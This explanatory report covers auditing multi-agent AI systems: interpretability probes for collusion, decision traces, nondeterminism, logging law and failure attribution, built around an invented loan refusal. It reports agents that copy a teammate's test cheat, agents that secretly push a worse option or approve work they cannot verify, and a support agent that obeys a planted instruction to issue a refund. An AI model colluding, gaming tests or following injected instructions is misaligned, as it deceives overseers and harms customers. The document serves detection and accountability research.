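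In Vaid's teams, agents could influence each other only from the second round on, when the file showed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked code that passed the tests as accepted. An agent could then see a teammate's cheat succeed. In a sense this is also a matter of inputs, because the cheat reaches the agent as text, and a tester could show a lone agent a file that contained one. But the tester would have to think of the cheat first, and in real use such a file exists only because another agent cheated. The experiments also show only what the agents did, not what changed inside them.

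### Combining probes from several agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect collusion, a property of a group, from the internal states of the group's members. In their main test, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, some agents also get a private channel and a secret instruction to push the worse option.

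A probe gives each agent a score, and a formula combines the four scores into one number. The simplest formula takes the highest score. Another, for groups with two colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the first formula gives 2.0 and the second gives 1.7. On a committee discussing a fraud case, all the agents might have high scores, such as 1.9, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.7. The first formula would then give 1.9, almost the same as before, but the second would give only 0.1. Rose and colleagues found no formula that worked best everywhere.

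On new committee cases, the probes separated collusive from honest runs perfectly in all four open models tested. The best method for each model was also nearly perfect (AUROC of at least 0.99) on a blackjack game in which two players secretly cooperated. On six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing, the results were weaker but still above chance. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38 percent of the collusive runs.

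The probes did worst with agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough information to check it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one of them did something labelled as collusion, such as approving work it couldn't verify. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. The label may be part of the problem, since the agents expressed an intention to collude in only 2 of the 229 rounds, according to the language model that judged them. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the other cases were collusion or just poor judgement.

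### Instruction or decision?

In Rose and colleagues' main test, every colluder was told to collude and no honest agent was. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it. To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman added refusers, which received the same instruction with a note that they had declined, and then refused to take part. They also let some agents choose whether to collude.

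The three probes differed only in their training examples. The first followed the recipe of Rose and colleagues. The second had the refusers and other innocent groups added as negative examples. The third was trained on the free choices, where all agents had the same prompt. The table gives the AUROC for each reported comparison.

| Comparison | Published recipe | Refusers added | Free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
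| Colluders and refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, after deleting the instruction | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The published recipe did not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. Adding refusers to the training examples seemed to solve the problem, but most of the improvement disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. This test is imperfect because the deletion gave the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on. The drop was also smaller in two other models, to AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.80. But the probe trained on free choices kept more of its accuracy after the same deletion, so deleting the text did not make detection impossible.

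The agents' decisions therefore seem to leave a weak trace in their activations. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the best version of the free-choice probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

Erasing the direction a probe has learned can show whether the model uses it. When Mohsin and Rahman did this in the colluders, successful collusion fell from 41 to 26 percent of attempts, while erasing a random direction made no real difference. But adding the direction to refusers didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly detect a goal the agent holds and hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from.

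These probes also don't clearly detect an interaction. In an early version of the benchmark, a probe caught every lone "colluder", an agent that had no partner to collude with. Combining the scores of several agents can show that two of them are in a similar state, but it doesn't show that they agreed on anything. An auditor who sees a high score would need other evidence, such as the messages between the agents, before calling it a conspiracy. (Researchers also use probes to look for the step at which a run went wrong.)

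### When do explanations of the parts add up?

Exact descriptions of what each component does can be combined. Write f₁ for the document reader and f₂ for a scoring model, and let g₁ and g₂ be descriptions that predict their outputs. If g₁ is right about every file, and g₂ is right about every income that the reader can report, then

$$g_2(g_1(x)) = f_2(f_1(x))$$

The description of the scoring model has to hold for the incomes the reader reports, including wrong ones. A description tested only on correct incomes may fail when the reader makes a mistake. The investigator also needs an exact description of whatever connects the components, such as a routing rule or a vote.

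Approximate descriptions lose accuracy when combined. If five components each have a description that is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right in 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of cases. With 14 components, the figure is below half. Without independence, the figure for five components can range from 75 percent, if the errors never occur together, to 95 percent, if they always do.

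When the outputs are numbers, the damage depends on what the next component does with an error. Suppose g₁ is never off by more than ε₁ and g₂ by more than ε₂, and that changing the input of f₂ by one unit changes its output by at most L. Then

$$|f_2(f_1(x)) - g_2(g_1(x))| \le L\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

For example, say the description of the document reader is accurate to within 100 euros, each euro changes the estimated risk by at most 0.00015, and the description of each scoring model is accurate to within 0.01. The predicted risk can then be off by 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025. The three scoring models in the loan case vote to refuse above 0.20:

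| Model | Actual risk | Range of possible predictions | Predicted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.215 to 0.265 | Refuse |
| B | 0.22 | 0.195 to 0.245 | Either |
| C | 0.11 | 0.085 to 0.135 | Approve |

All three descriptions are fairly accurate, but the prediction for model B could fall on either side of the limit, and model B's output determines the outcome. The same uncertainty about model C would make no difference. So an investigator can't judge whether a description of a component is good enough without knowing how the system uses that component's output.

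People also want more from an explanation than predictions of a model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. For example, one program can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another can calculate 100 × 101 / 2. Both get 5,050, so a description of one correctly predicts the other's answer but doesn't help find a bug in the other's code.

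The messages between components in a pipeline are intermediate steps of the whole system. If an investigator can predict every message, their explanation matches the system at those steps, even if they don't know what happens inside each component. That may be enough to trace how the misread income affected the loan decision, but not to explain why the reader misread it.

An exact description of a combined system may be too long to understand, even when each part can be described briefly. In the voting example, three trees with 100 leaves each can have a million combinations of leaves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, a good explanation is much shorter than a list of everything it explains.

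### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

Some experimental systems let agents pass hidden states directly to each other instead of readable messages. If the document reader sends the text "income: 2,400 euros", anyone can compare it with the payslips. An investigator can also change the figure to 2,900 and rerun the rest of the system. If the document reader sends a vector of 4,096 numbers, the investigator can store it and replay the case, but can't see what income it represents, or whether it represents an income.

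A vector can also hold far more than a short message. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most about 166 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits. The receiving agent may use only a small part of that, but the investigator doesn't know in advance which part.

Probes and autoencoders could help decode the vectors, under the same conditions as before. A probe trained on the sender may detect the income correctly while the receiver responds to something else in the vector. If the two agents are different models, the system may also need a trained translator between their internal representations, which would also need explaining. The investigator could replace the vector with one from a run in which the reader got the income right. If the loan is then approved, something in the original vector caused the refusal, but the two vectors may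 differ in many ways besides the income.

Readable messages don't reveal everything either. In 57 percent of Mohsin and Rahman's committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. But people can check text without special tools. A developer could ask the sender to include a written summary with each vector, but the summary, like the lender's refusal letter, might not match what the next agent used.

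## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

Suppose the applicant in the loan case complains eight months after the refusal. The payslips still show an income of 2,900 euros a month, but by then the AI vendor may have replaced its document reader with a newer model. Anyone checking the decision depends on the trace the companies kept.

### A trace of the refused loan

For each component, a usable trace would hold the version, the company that operated it, the full input (including any instructions), the full output, and any calls to tools such as databases. It would also hold the router's choice and each model's score and vote before the count. With some invented details, a shortened record might read:

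1. 14:02:07. The AI vendor's document router, version 3.1, received a file of three pages. Its rule sends files of up to three pages to the cheaper reader, so it chose that one.
2. 14:02:09. The AI vendor's cheaper reader, version 5, received images of the three pages and an instruction to report the monthly income. It returned 2,400 euros.
3. 14:02:10. The credit-data firm's scoring models A, B and C, all version 12, received that income and the applicant's repayment record. They returned 0.24, 0.22 and 0.11.
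4. 14:02:10. The credit-data firm's voting rule, with a limit of 0.20, counted two votes to refuse and one to approve.
5. 14:02:11. The lender's first letter agent looked up the case in the lender's database. It received the decision and the income, and passed on both.
6. 14:02:15. The lender's second letter agent received the decision, the income and an instruction to give a reason. It drafted a refusal that cites low income.
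7. 14:02:18. The lender's third letter agent received the draft and approved the wording.

An auditor could find the misreading by comparing the images in entry 2 with the output. Entry 6 also shows that the agent that wrote the letter never received the scores or the votes, so the agent gave the only reason it could find.

Without the images, nobody could rule out that the applicant had uploaded a different payslip. If entry 4 contained only the word "refuse", the auditor would not learn that the scores averaged 0.19, below the limit. Without the companies' names, the applicant would not know whom to ask about the reader.

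It should also be hard to change the record afterwards. The scheme for decision records that Solozobov describes includes sequence numbers and a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so a later change to entry 2 would no longer match entry 3. (A company that controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so it would help to deposit the latest one with an outsider.)

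### How much do missing fields matter?

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to diagnose a failure from an incomplete trace. They ran three agent systems on research, web and programming tasks and collected 220 failed runs in a dataset called TraceElephant. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it happened. The researchers then tested whether an AI investigator could identify both, using either the full trace or a reduced one.

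| What the investigator could read | Named the right component | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the task, the agents' settings, the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The step that caused a failure was hardest to find when inputs were missing from the record. A component's output may look wrong because the component made a mistake or because it received bad information, and an investigator often can't tell which without the input. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in an older dataset that contains only outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 percent of them.

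The full trace was far from sufficient, since the investigator still got the step wrong in 70 percent of cases. The figures in the table also come from tests in which the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with full traces fell to 59 percent for the component and 26 percent for the step. A lender usually doesn't have the correct answer, because nobody knows at the time whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

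The experts' labels are also somewhat uncertain. Their first independent judgements scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the unclear cases together.

### Why a rerun can give a different result

An investigator can also use a trace to run the case again, for example with the income corrected to 2,900 euros. But if rerunning the case unchanged would also have given a different result, the investigator can't conclude that the correction caused the difference.

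One source of variation is sampling, the random choice of each token from the model's probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula, and recording its starting value, the seed, lets the same numbers be generated again. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always takes the most likely token. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling, so the probabilities themselves can still differ between runs.

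They differ because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1010$$

Real models keep more digits, but they add up very many numbers. The order in which they add them can depend on how many other customers are using the service, because a server processes requests in batches and the software may split up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one.

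Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, demonstrates the effect. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

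The type and number of processors can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Long answers are more vulnerable because one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one setup. On another, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, nearly all the variation in accuracy disappeared.

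In the loan case, the reader might have assigned almost equal probabilities to 4 and 9 as the second digit of the income. The load on the vendor's server could then have determined whether the reader output 2,400 or 2,900 euros.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use a fixed order of addition in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. In their tests, these layers gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors. The method is also faster than an earlier fix by Yuan and colleagues. A company that runs its own models could use it, but a lender that rents a model can't change the vendor's software.

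Cooper and colleagues also found that one model's template inserted the current date into every prompt, so when tests ran past midnight, their inputs changed. This looked at first like a hardware effect. A trace should therefore contain the exact text the model received, including everything the software added.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding can have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the router selects, and the layer's output may then change a lot.

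In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in two software engines. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. One engine was for serving answers and the other for training, so two runs on the same service would probably differ less.

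Ma and colleagues then recorded the experts chosen in the first engine and forced the second engine to use them. This halved the gap between the two engines' token probabilities, bringing it close to the gap for a dense model. Recording the experts therefore helps, though it doesn't remove the ordinary rounding differences. At one byte per expert selection, the record for a 300-token answer takes up about 115 kilobytes, compared with one or two kilobytes for the text of the answer.

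Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert may process at once and drop the rest. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) notes that under some dropping rules, shuffling the requests in a batch can change which tokens are dropped. To reproduce one applicant's result exactly, the vendor might then need to rerun other customers' requests alongside the applicant's.

### Identical snapshots that replay differently

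Agents also depend on the state of the software around them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether a saved snapshot is enough to continue a run exactly as it originally went. The tools in the test environment failed at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time. A fixed script replaced the AI model, so none of the variation came from a model.

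Each of 24 saved states was restored five times from identical snapshots, and every copy started with the same seed. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The copies differed from the original run because the snapshot did not record the run's position in the stream of random numbers. The original had already used some of the numbers when Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the snapshot, but each copy started again from the beginning. All the copies therefore used the same numbers as each other, but not the ones the original used next. Once the snapshot included the position, every copy matched the original in every state.

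An auditor who checks a replay only by repeating it would therefore miss this error. The auditor has to compare the replay with the record of the original run in some detail, because the task's final grade was the same every time in these tests, where the script retried any tool that failed. No one has yet measured whether such differences change what a real AI agent does.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also sent a rented model identical requests with identical seeds, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, but a lender that rents its document reader shouldn't count on an exact replay.

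It can still learn something from repeated runs. If the reader returns 2,400 euros in 95 of 100 reruns, the misreading is a stable fault. If it never does, the chance of that reading is probably below 3 percent under the conditions of the test, because an error with a 3 percent chance would fail to appear in 100 runs only about 5 percent of the time:

$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Only the stored output proves that the reader component once returned 2,400 euros. An investigator can also rerun one component while keeping the stored outputs of the others, so that variation elsewhere doesn't affect the result.

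### What current standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for software logs. If the vendor, the credit-data firm and the lender all used them, their records would be much easier to combine. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields for an agent's run by how strongly it asks developers to record them:

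| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, name of the provider |
| Required under some conditions | Agent's name and version, requested model, seed |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, number of tokens |
| Opt-in | Messages to and from the model, its instructions, definitions of its tools |

A developer who records everything except the opt-in fields would store the reader's name and the length of its answer, but not the payslip or the figure of 2,400 euros. That is less than the "outputs only" condition in TraceElephant. The text of a database search and the documents it returns are also opt-in, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool definitions can be large, which are reasons not to record them by default.

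The list of agent fields also has no field for individual votes before they are counted or for the reasons behind a router's choice. It does have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which helps when a request passes through a router or gateway. But the service itself usually supplies the name of the model that answered, and verifying that name takes a different kind of audit.

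These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* redirects developers to a new repository. On August 21, 2026, that repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release, according to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry. Two voluntary government efforts from 2026 also concern agents: the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards agency, and Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI.

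### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, which include most systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

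The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as credit scoring, they would then apply from December 2, 2027 at the latest.

Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The Act therefore doesn't explicitly require a lender to store three separate votes or the text an agent received. Monitoring a combined system properly arguably requires these records, but a company might argue that the final score is enough.

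### Obstacles to keeping a full trace

The records of the loan decision are spread across three companies. Solozobov points out that even within a single organisation, a model and the rules applied to its scores may have separate logs, with different formats and retention periods. Such differences are harder to fix between companies. The vendor's log may contain an income reading of 2,400 euros under one case number, while the credit-data firm's log contains the score for that income under another. A shared case number in every message would link the two records. The lender would also need contracts requiring its suppliers to keep their records for as long as it keeps its own. If the minimum retention period were six months, a supplier could lawfully have deleted its log before the applicant complained in the eighth month.

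The credit-data firm may refuse to hand over its models because they are trade secrets. It could keep the models and give the lender a hash of each one at the time of the decision. In a dispute, an independent auditor bound by confidentiality can check that the firm's copy matches the hash and rerun the case. Hashes are less suitable for hiding short facts like an income. If there are only 10,000 plausible values, anyone can hash each one and see which matches, unless the firm appends a long, secret random number to the value before hashing it.

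Privacy conflicts more directly with checking. A payslip can include a name, an address and a tax number, and a full trace may copy them into the records of several agents. EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. A lender can reduce the copying by storing the payslip once, under strict access rules, and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Blacking out the figures would protect the applicant's privacy further but would destroy the evidence of the misreading.

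Storage costs depend on how a company writes its logs. An agent often receives the whole conversation so far at every step, so a simple log stores the first message again and again. If a run has 30 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs and outputs together come to

$$1000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 30) = 465{,}000$$

tokens, compared with 30,000 if the log stores each message once and refers back to it. Internal activations take far more space. A model with 48 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, produces almost 400 kilobytes per token, or about 118 megabytes for a 300-token answer. An investigator who wants to use a probe will therefore usually have to recompute the activations in a replay, with all the uncertainty that involves.

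Solozobov's scheme lets companies keep light records of most decisions and full records of a sample. The sample is enough to study how a system behaves in general, but an applicant whose case isn't in it has only the light record.

### What a complete log leaves open

Even if the lender kept everything, the log would not show why the reader misread a 9 as a 4, or whether the limit and the voting rule were sensible. It also would not show what the better reader would have returned, because that reader never processed this file. A hash chain protects entries only from later changes, so if the vendor's software recorded the wrong model name, the chain will preserve the mistake.

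Human review is especially hard to check. Suppose an employee of the lender had to confirm each refusal, and the log has a confirmation four seconds after the case appeared on the screen. The employee probably didn't have time to compare the payslips with the income. But even ten minutes wouldn't prove that they read the file, since they may have been on the phone. Solozobov concedes that trace data alone cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one.

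## When a chain of agents fails, can the agent at fault be found?

Even with a complete trace, someone has to work out which action made a run fail. In the loan case this is quick, because the trace has only seven entries and the payslips contradict the second one. Agents that plan a trip or repair a program may take 150 steps, and there may be no step that looks like an error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program reports an error at the point of failure, while an agent can make a bad decision early and continue for many steps before the damage appears. By then other agents may have built on the mistake. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact, a misrouted message or a faulty tool call can spread through several rounds of work and make it hard to tell where the trouble began.

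Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step that caused a failed run. The usual definition imagines correcting one step and letting the run continue. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run as it would have gone with step t corrected. Step t is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success, and the cause is the earliest decisive error:

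$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, state it in this form. Applied to the refused loan, it gives:

| Entry in the trace | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Router picks the cheaper reader | Pick the better reader | Approve |
| 2. Reader returns 2,400 euros | Return 2,900 euros | Approve |
| 4. Rule counts the votes | Average the scores | Approve |
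| 6. Agent blames low income | Give the votes as the reason | Refuse |

The misreading in entry 2 is the earliest obvious mistake, but changing entry 1, which came first, would also have produced an approval. That change counts as a correction only if sending a three-page file to the cheaper reader was an error. The router followed its rule exactly, so applying the formula requires a judgment about what the router should have done.

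### Asking a language model to read the log

Most work on failure attribution starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts marked the agent and the step at fault in each run, reaching agreement on the labels over several rounds. Of these runs, 126 come from agent teams assembled by software and average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 29 steps.

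The benchmark came with three ways of asking a language model for the culprit. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and answers. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and judges whether the decisive error has just occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. Wang, Wu and colleagues give these results for tests in which the model also knew the correct answer to the task:

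| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 61% | 13% | 50% | 5% |
| Step by step | 40% | 27% | 36% | 7% |
| Binary search | 44% | 24% | 52% | 7% |

Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the faulty step, because one agent may act ten times in a run and picking any of those actions identifies the right agent. On short runs, the all-at-once method was the best at finding the agent, but it did worse than guessing when it had to find the step.

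In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in October. On the long runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82 percent of cases and the right step in 36 percent. On the short runs, the figures were 67 and 51 percent. The long-run percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs. If so, Opus 5 named the right step in ten of them and the older Opus 4.8 in eleven. Even with so few runs, the improvement since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance. Still, a developer who started at the step Opus 5 named in a long run would be looking in the wrong place nearly two-thirds of the time.

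Small models did far worse when prompted for an answer, but their activations contained more information than their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe to score each step from the hidden state at its end, then chose the step with the highest score. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14 percent of short runs and 7 percent of long ones. The probe found it in 48 percent of short runs and 29 percent of long ones, not far below Opus 5.

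The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark, while the model answered without examples. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from regularities in the benchmark, such as where in a run the experts' chosen step tends to fall. A further experiment gives some evidence that the model itself locates the step. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier text, that concentrated on the failing step. They then steered other heads, which shape the answer, toward the step the first group had concentrated on. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 14 to 30 percent on short runs and from 7 to 11 percent on long runs, where the gain is probably one extra case. They tested both techniques only on models with up to seven billion parameters.

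### Why a transcript can't separate causes from coincidences

A model that reads a finished log has a record of only one run. Determining whether a step caused the failure also requires knowing what would have happened if that step had been different.

Suppose a search agent returns an outdated price list, and a writing agent then quotes an outdated price to a customer. The writing agent may have copied the price from the list, or it may have ignored the list and used the same price learned in training. The transcript could be identical in both cases. When an investigator replaces the list with a current one and reruns the writing agent, the error disappears only if the agent copied the price from the list.

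Collecting more transcripts doesn't by itself identify the agent at fault. A system may call its checking agent more often on hard tasks, which also fail more often. The checker would then appear in most failed runs, even if it prevented some failures and caused none.

Readers can use their own knowledge to interpret a log. They can see that 2,400 does not match the payslip, and they can reasonably expect a lower income to affect a scoring model's output. Reading can therefore find errors and suggest which one mattered. It is least reliable for determining whether an error changed the outcome, which the definition of a decisive step requires.

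A reader can also wrongly blame the step where the harm occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a customer message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

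### Graphs, repeated runs and trained investigators

Wang, Wu and colleagues try to get more out of a single log by reconstructing how information moved through it. Their method, CHIEF, works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the run into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links each output to the steps that used it. The result is a causal graph.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down what a good result would have looked like. It then works backward from the end to find subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
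3. For each suspect step, it asks whether the inputs were already wrong. If so, suspicion moves upstream. It also drops errors that a later step put right.

CHIEF has a separate rule for loops. It blames the planning agent if that agent keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated error messages, and the executing agent if it fails every time even though the planner keeps trying sensible alternatives.

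CHIEF's last stage is called counterfactual, but a language model only judges from the log what would have happened, without rerunning anything. A link that the model invented in the first stage can lead it to blame the wrong agent. CHIEF also used human solutions to similar tasks from the two collections that supplied the benchmark's tasks, though never the solution to the case at hand. The graph alone did little to help find the agent at fault. With only the first stage, accuracy on long runs fell from 50 to 38 percent for the agent but rose from 5 to 19 percent for the step.

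FAMAS, another method in their comparison, runs the same task many times and looks for actions that occur more often in failures. AgenTracer takes a different approach, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTracer*, describe as training a small model to be the investigator. They obtained labelled examples by replaying failed runs with changed actions and by inserting faults into runs. If a run fails after someone plants an error at step 12, the right answer for that run is known. A model with eight billion parameters then learned to name the step. The comparison on Who&When, again with the correct answer available, came out like this:

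| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 61% | 13% | 50% | 5% | 22,000 |
| FAMAS | 56% | 24% | 62% | 41% | 432,000 |
| AgenTracer | 70% | 43% | 69% | 21% | – |
| CHIEF | 77% | 52% | 78% | 29% | 55,000 |

FAMAS did best at finding the faulty step in long runs, but it cost about eight times as much as CHIEF, and its statistics can't rule out coincidences like the busy checker. AgenTracer beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18 points when it came out, and its feedback improved existing agent systems' performance by 5 to 14 percent. Newer general models have since caught up. In the rerun by Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 only read the log and matched or beat AgenTracer's accuracy in finding the faulty step on both kinds of run, though on a smaller test set.

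Planting errors also solves a problem with the labels, since experts who mark the faulty step from a log have to guess what correcting it would have done. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its pipeline exactly replays the start of a successful run and then injects an error, so nothing before that point can be responsible. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

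### Running forward from a changed step

The most direct test is to change a step in the failed run and see what happens. Shah's method restores the exact state before a step, has the same model redo that step, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times for each step and compares how often the run still fails. If 95 percent of runs fail when the model redoes a tool call but only 30 percent fail when it redoes a decision, the decision mattered more.

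Repeating an early step also reruns every later step, which may then turn out differently. Looking up the customer's order may therefore appear to cause the refund, only because the agent reconsiders the refund afterwards. To correct for this, Shah blames the latest step whose repetition still makes a statistically clear difference, after which the outcome is more or less fixed.

Rerunning a model to see whether it caused the failure works only if its output sometimes varies. If the cheaper reader in the loan case returned 2,400 euros every time, rerunning it would never reverse the decision against the applicant, and the reader would seem not to be at fault. The investigator would have to set the figure to 2,900 instead. Shah's software allows this, but somebody has to know the correct figure.

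Cost is another obstacle. Testing each step of a 150-step run 20 times, with every rerun continuing to the end, would take more than 200,000 agent steps. Real tools with side effects are also out of bounds, since nobody wants to issue a refund 20 times to find out why it happened once. Shah's published checks use small artificial cases with a known cause, such as a three-step run whose middle step decides the outcome. The method found the right step there, which is a minimum requirement and says little about messy runs. (When two errors cause a failure only together, Shah's software divides the credit with Shapley values, which raises the question of how responsibility should be shared.)

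A compromise that takes less computation is to read the record of the run first and rerun only the steps that seem faulty. *REFLECT* picks a step that may be faulty, replays the run with a fix designed for that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome to refine the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to look for them.

### A planner errs and a checker misses it

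Suppose a company uses four AI agents to book a three-night business trip with a budget of 400 euros. The planner finds a hotel that charges 120 euros per night but notes only "hotel: 120 euros". The executor adds a 200-euro flight and gets a total of 320 euros. The checker, which can open the hotel's page, approves the total. The booking agent then books the trip, and the bill is 560 euros.

Let the planner make this mistake in 20 percent of attempts and the checker miss it in 40 percent, while the other two agents just do as they are told. If the checker notices, the system looks for a cheaper hotel. Repeating each step then gives:

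| Step repeated | Runs that still exceed the budget |
|---|---|
| Planner | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |
| Executor | 40% |
| Checker | 40% |
| Booking agent | 100% |

Under the definition in Who&When, the planner is at fault, because its note is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the trip. Under Shah's rule, the checker is at fault, because its step is the last one at which another attempt could still have helped. According to *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), TraceElephant, the dataset of full traces, uses a third definition, based on when failure became inevitable. The checker is at fault under that definition too, because somebody could still have caught the mistake until the approval.

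All of these answers are calculated correctly. A developer with time to fix one agent might well start with the planner, because a better attempt there prevents the most failures. But if the company had told its customers that a checker reviews every booking, an auditor would want to know why the check failed. Under the earliest-error definition, the checker can't be found at fault, because a reviewer is never responsible for missing someone else's mistake. That would benefit a lender whose employee approves refusals after four seconds.

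### How often do later agents repair a mistake?

The error rates for the planner and checker in the example were invented. In October 2025, *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak) measured real ones. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result and could change it. Each agent gave its answer as a letter, so anyone with the answer key could trace an error through the pipeline.

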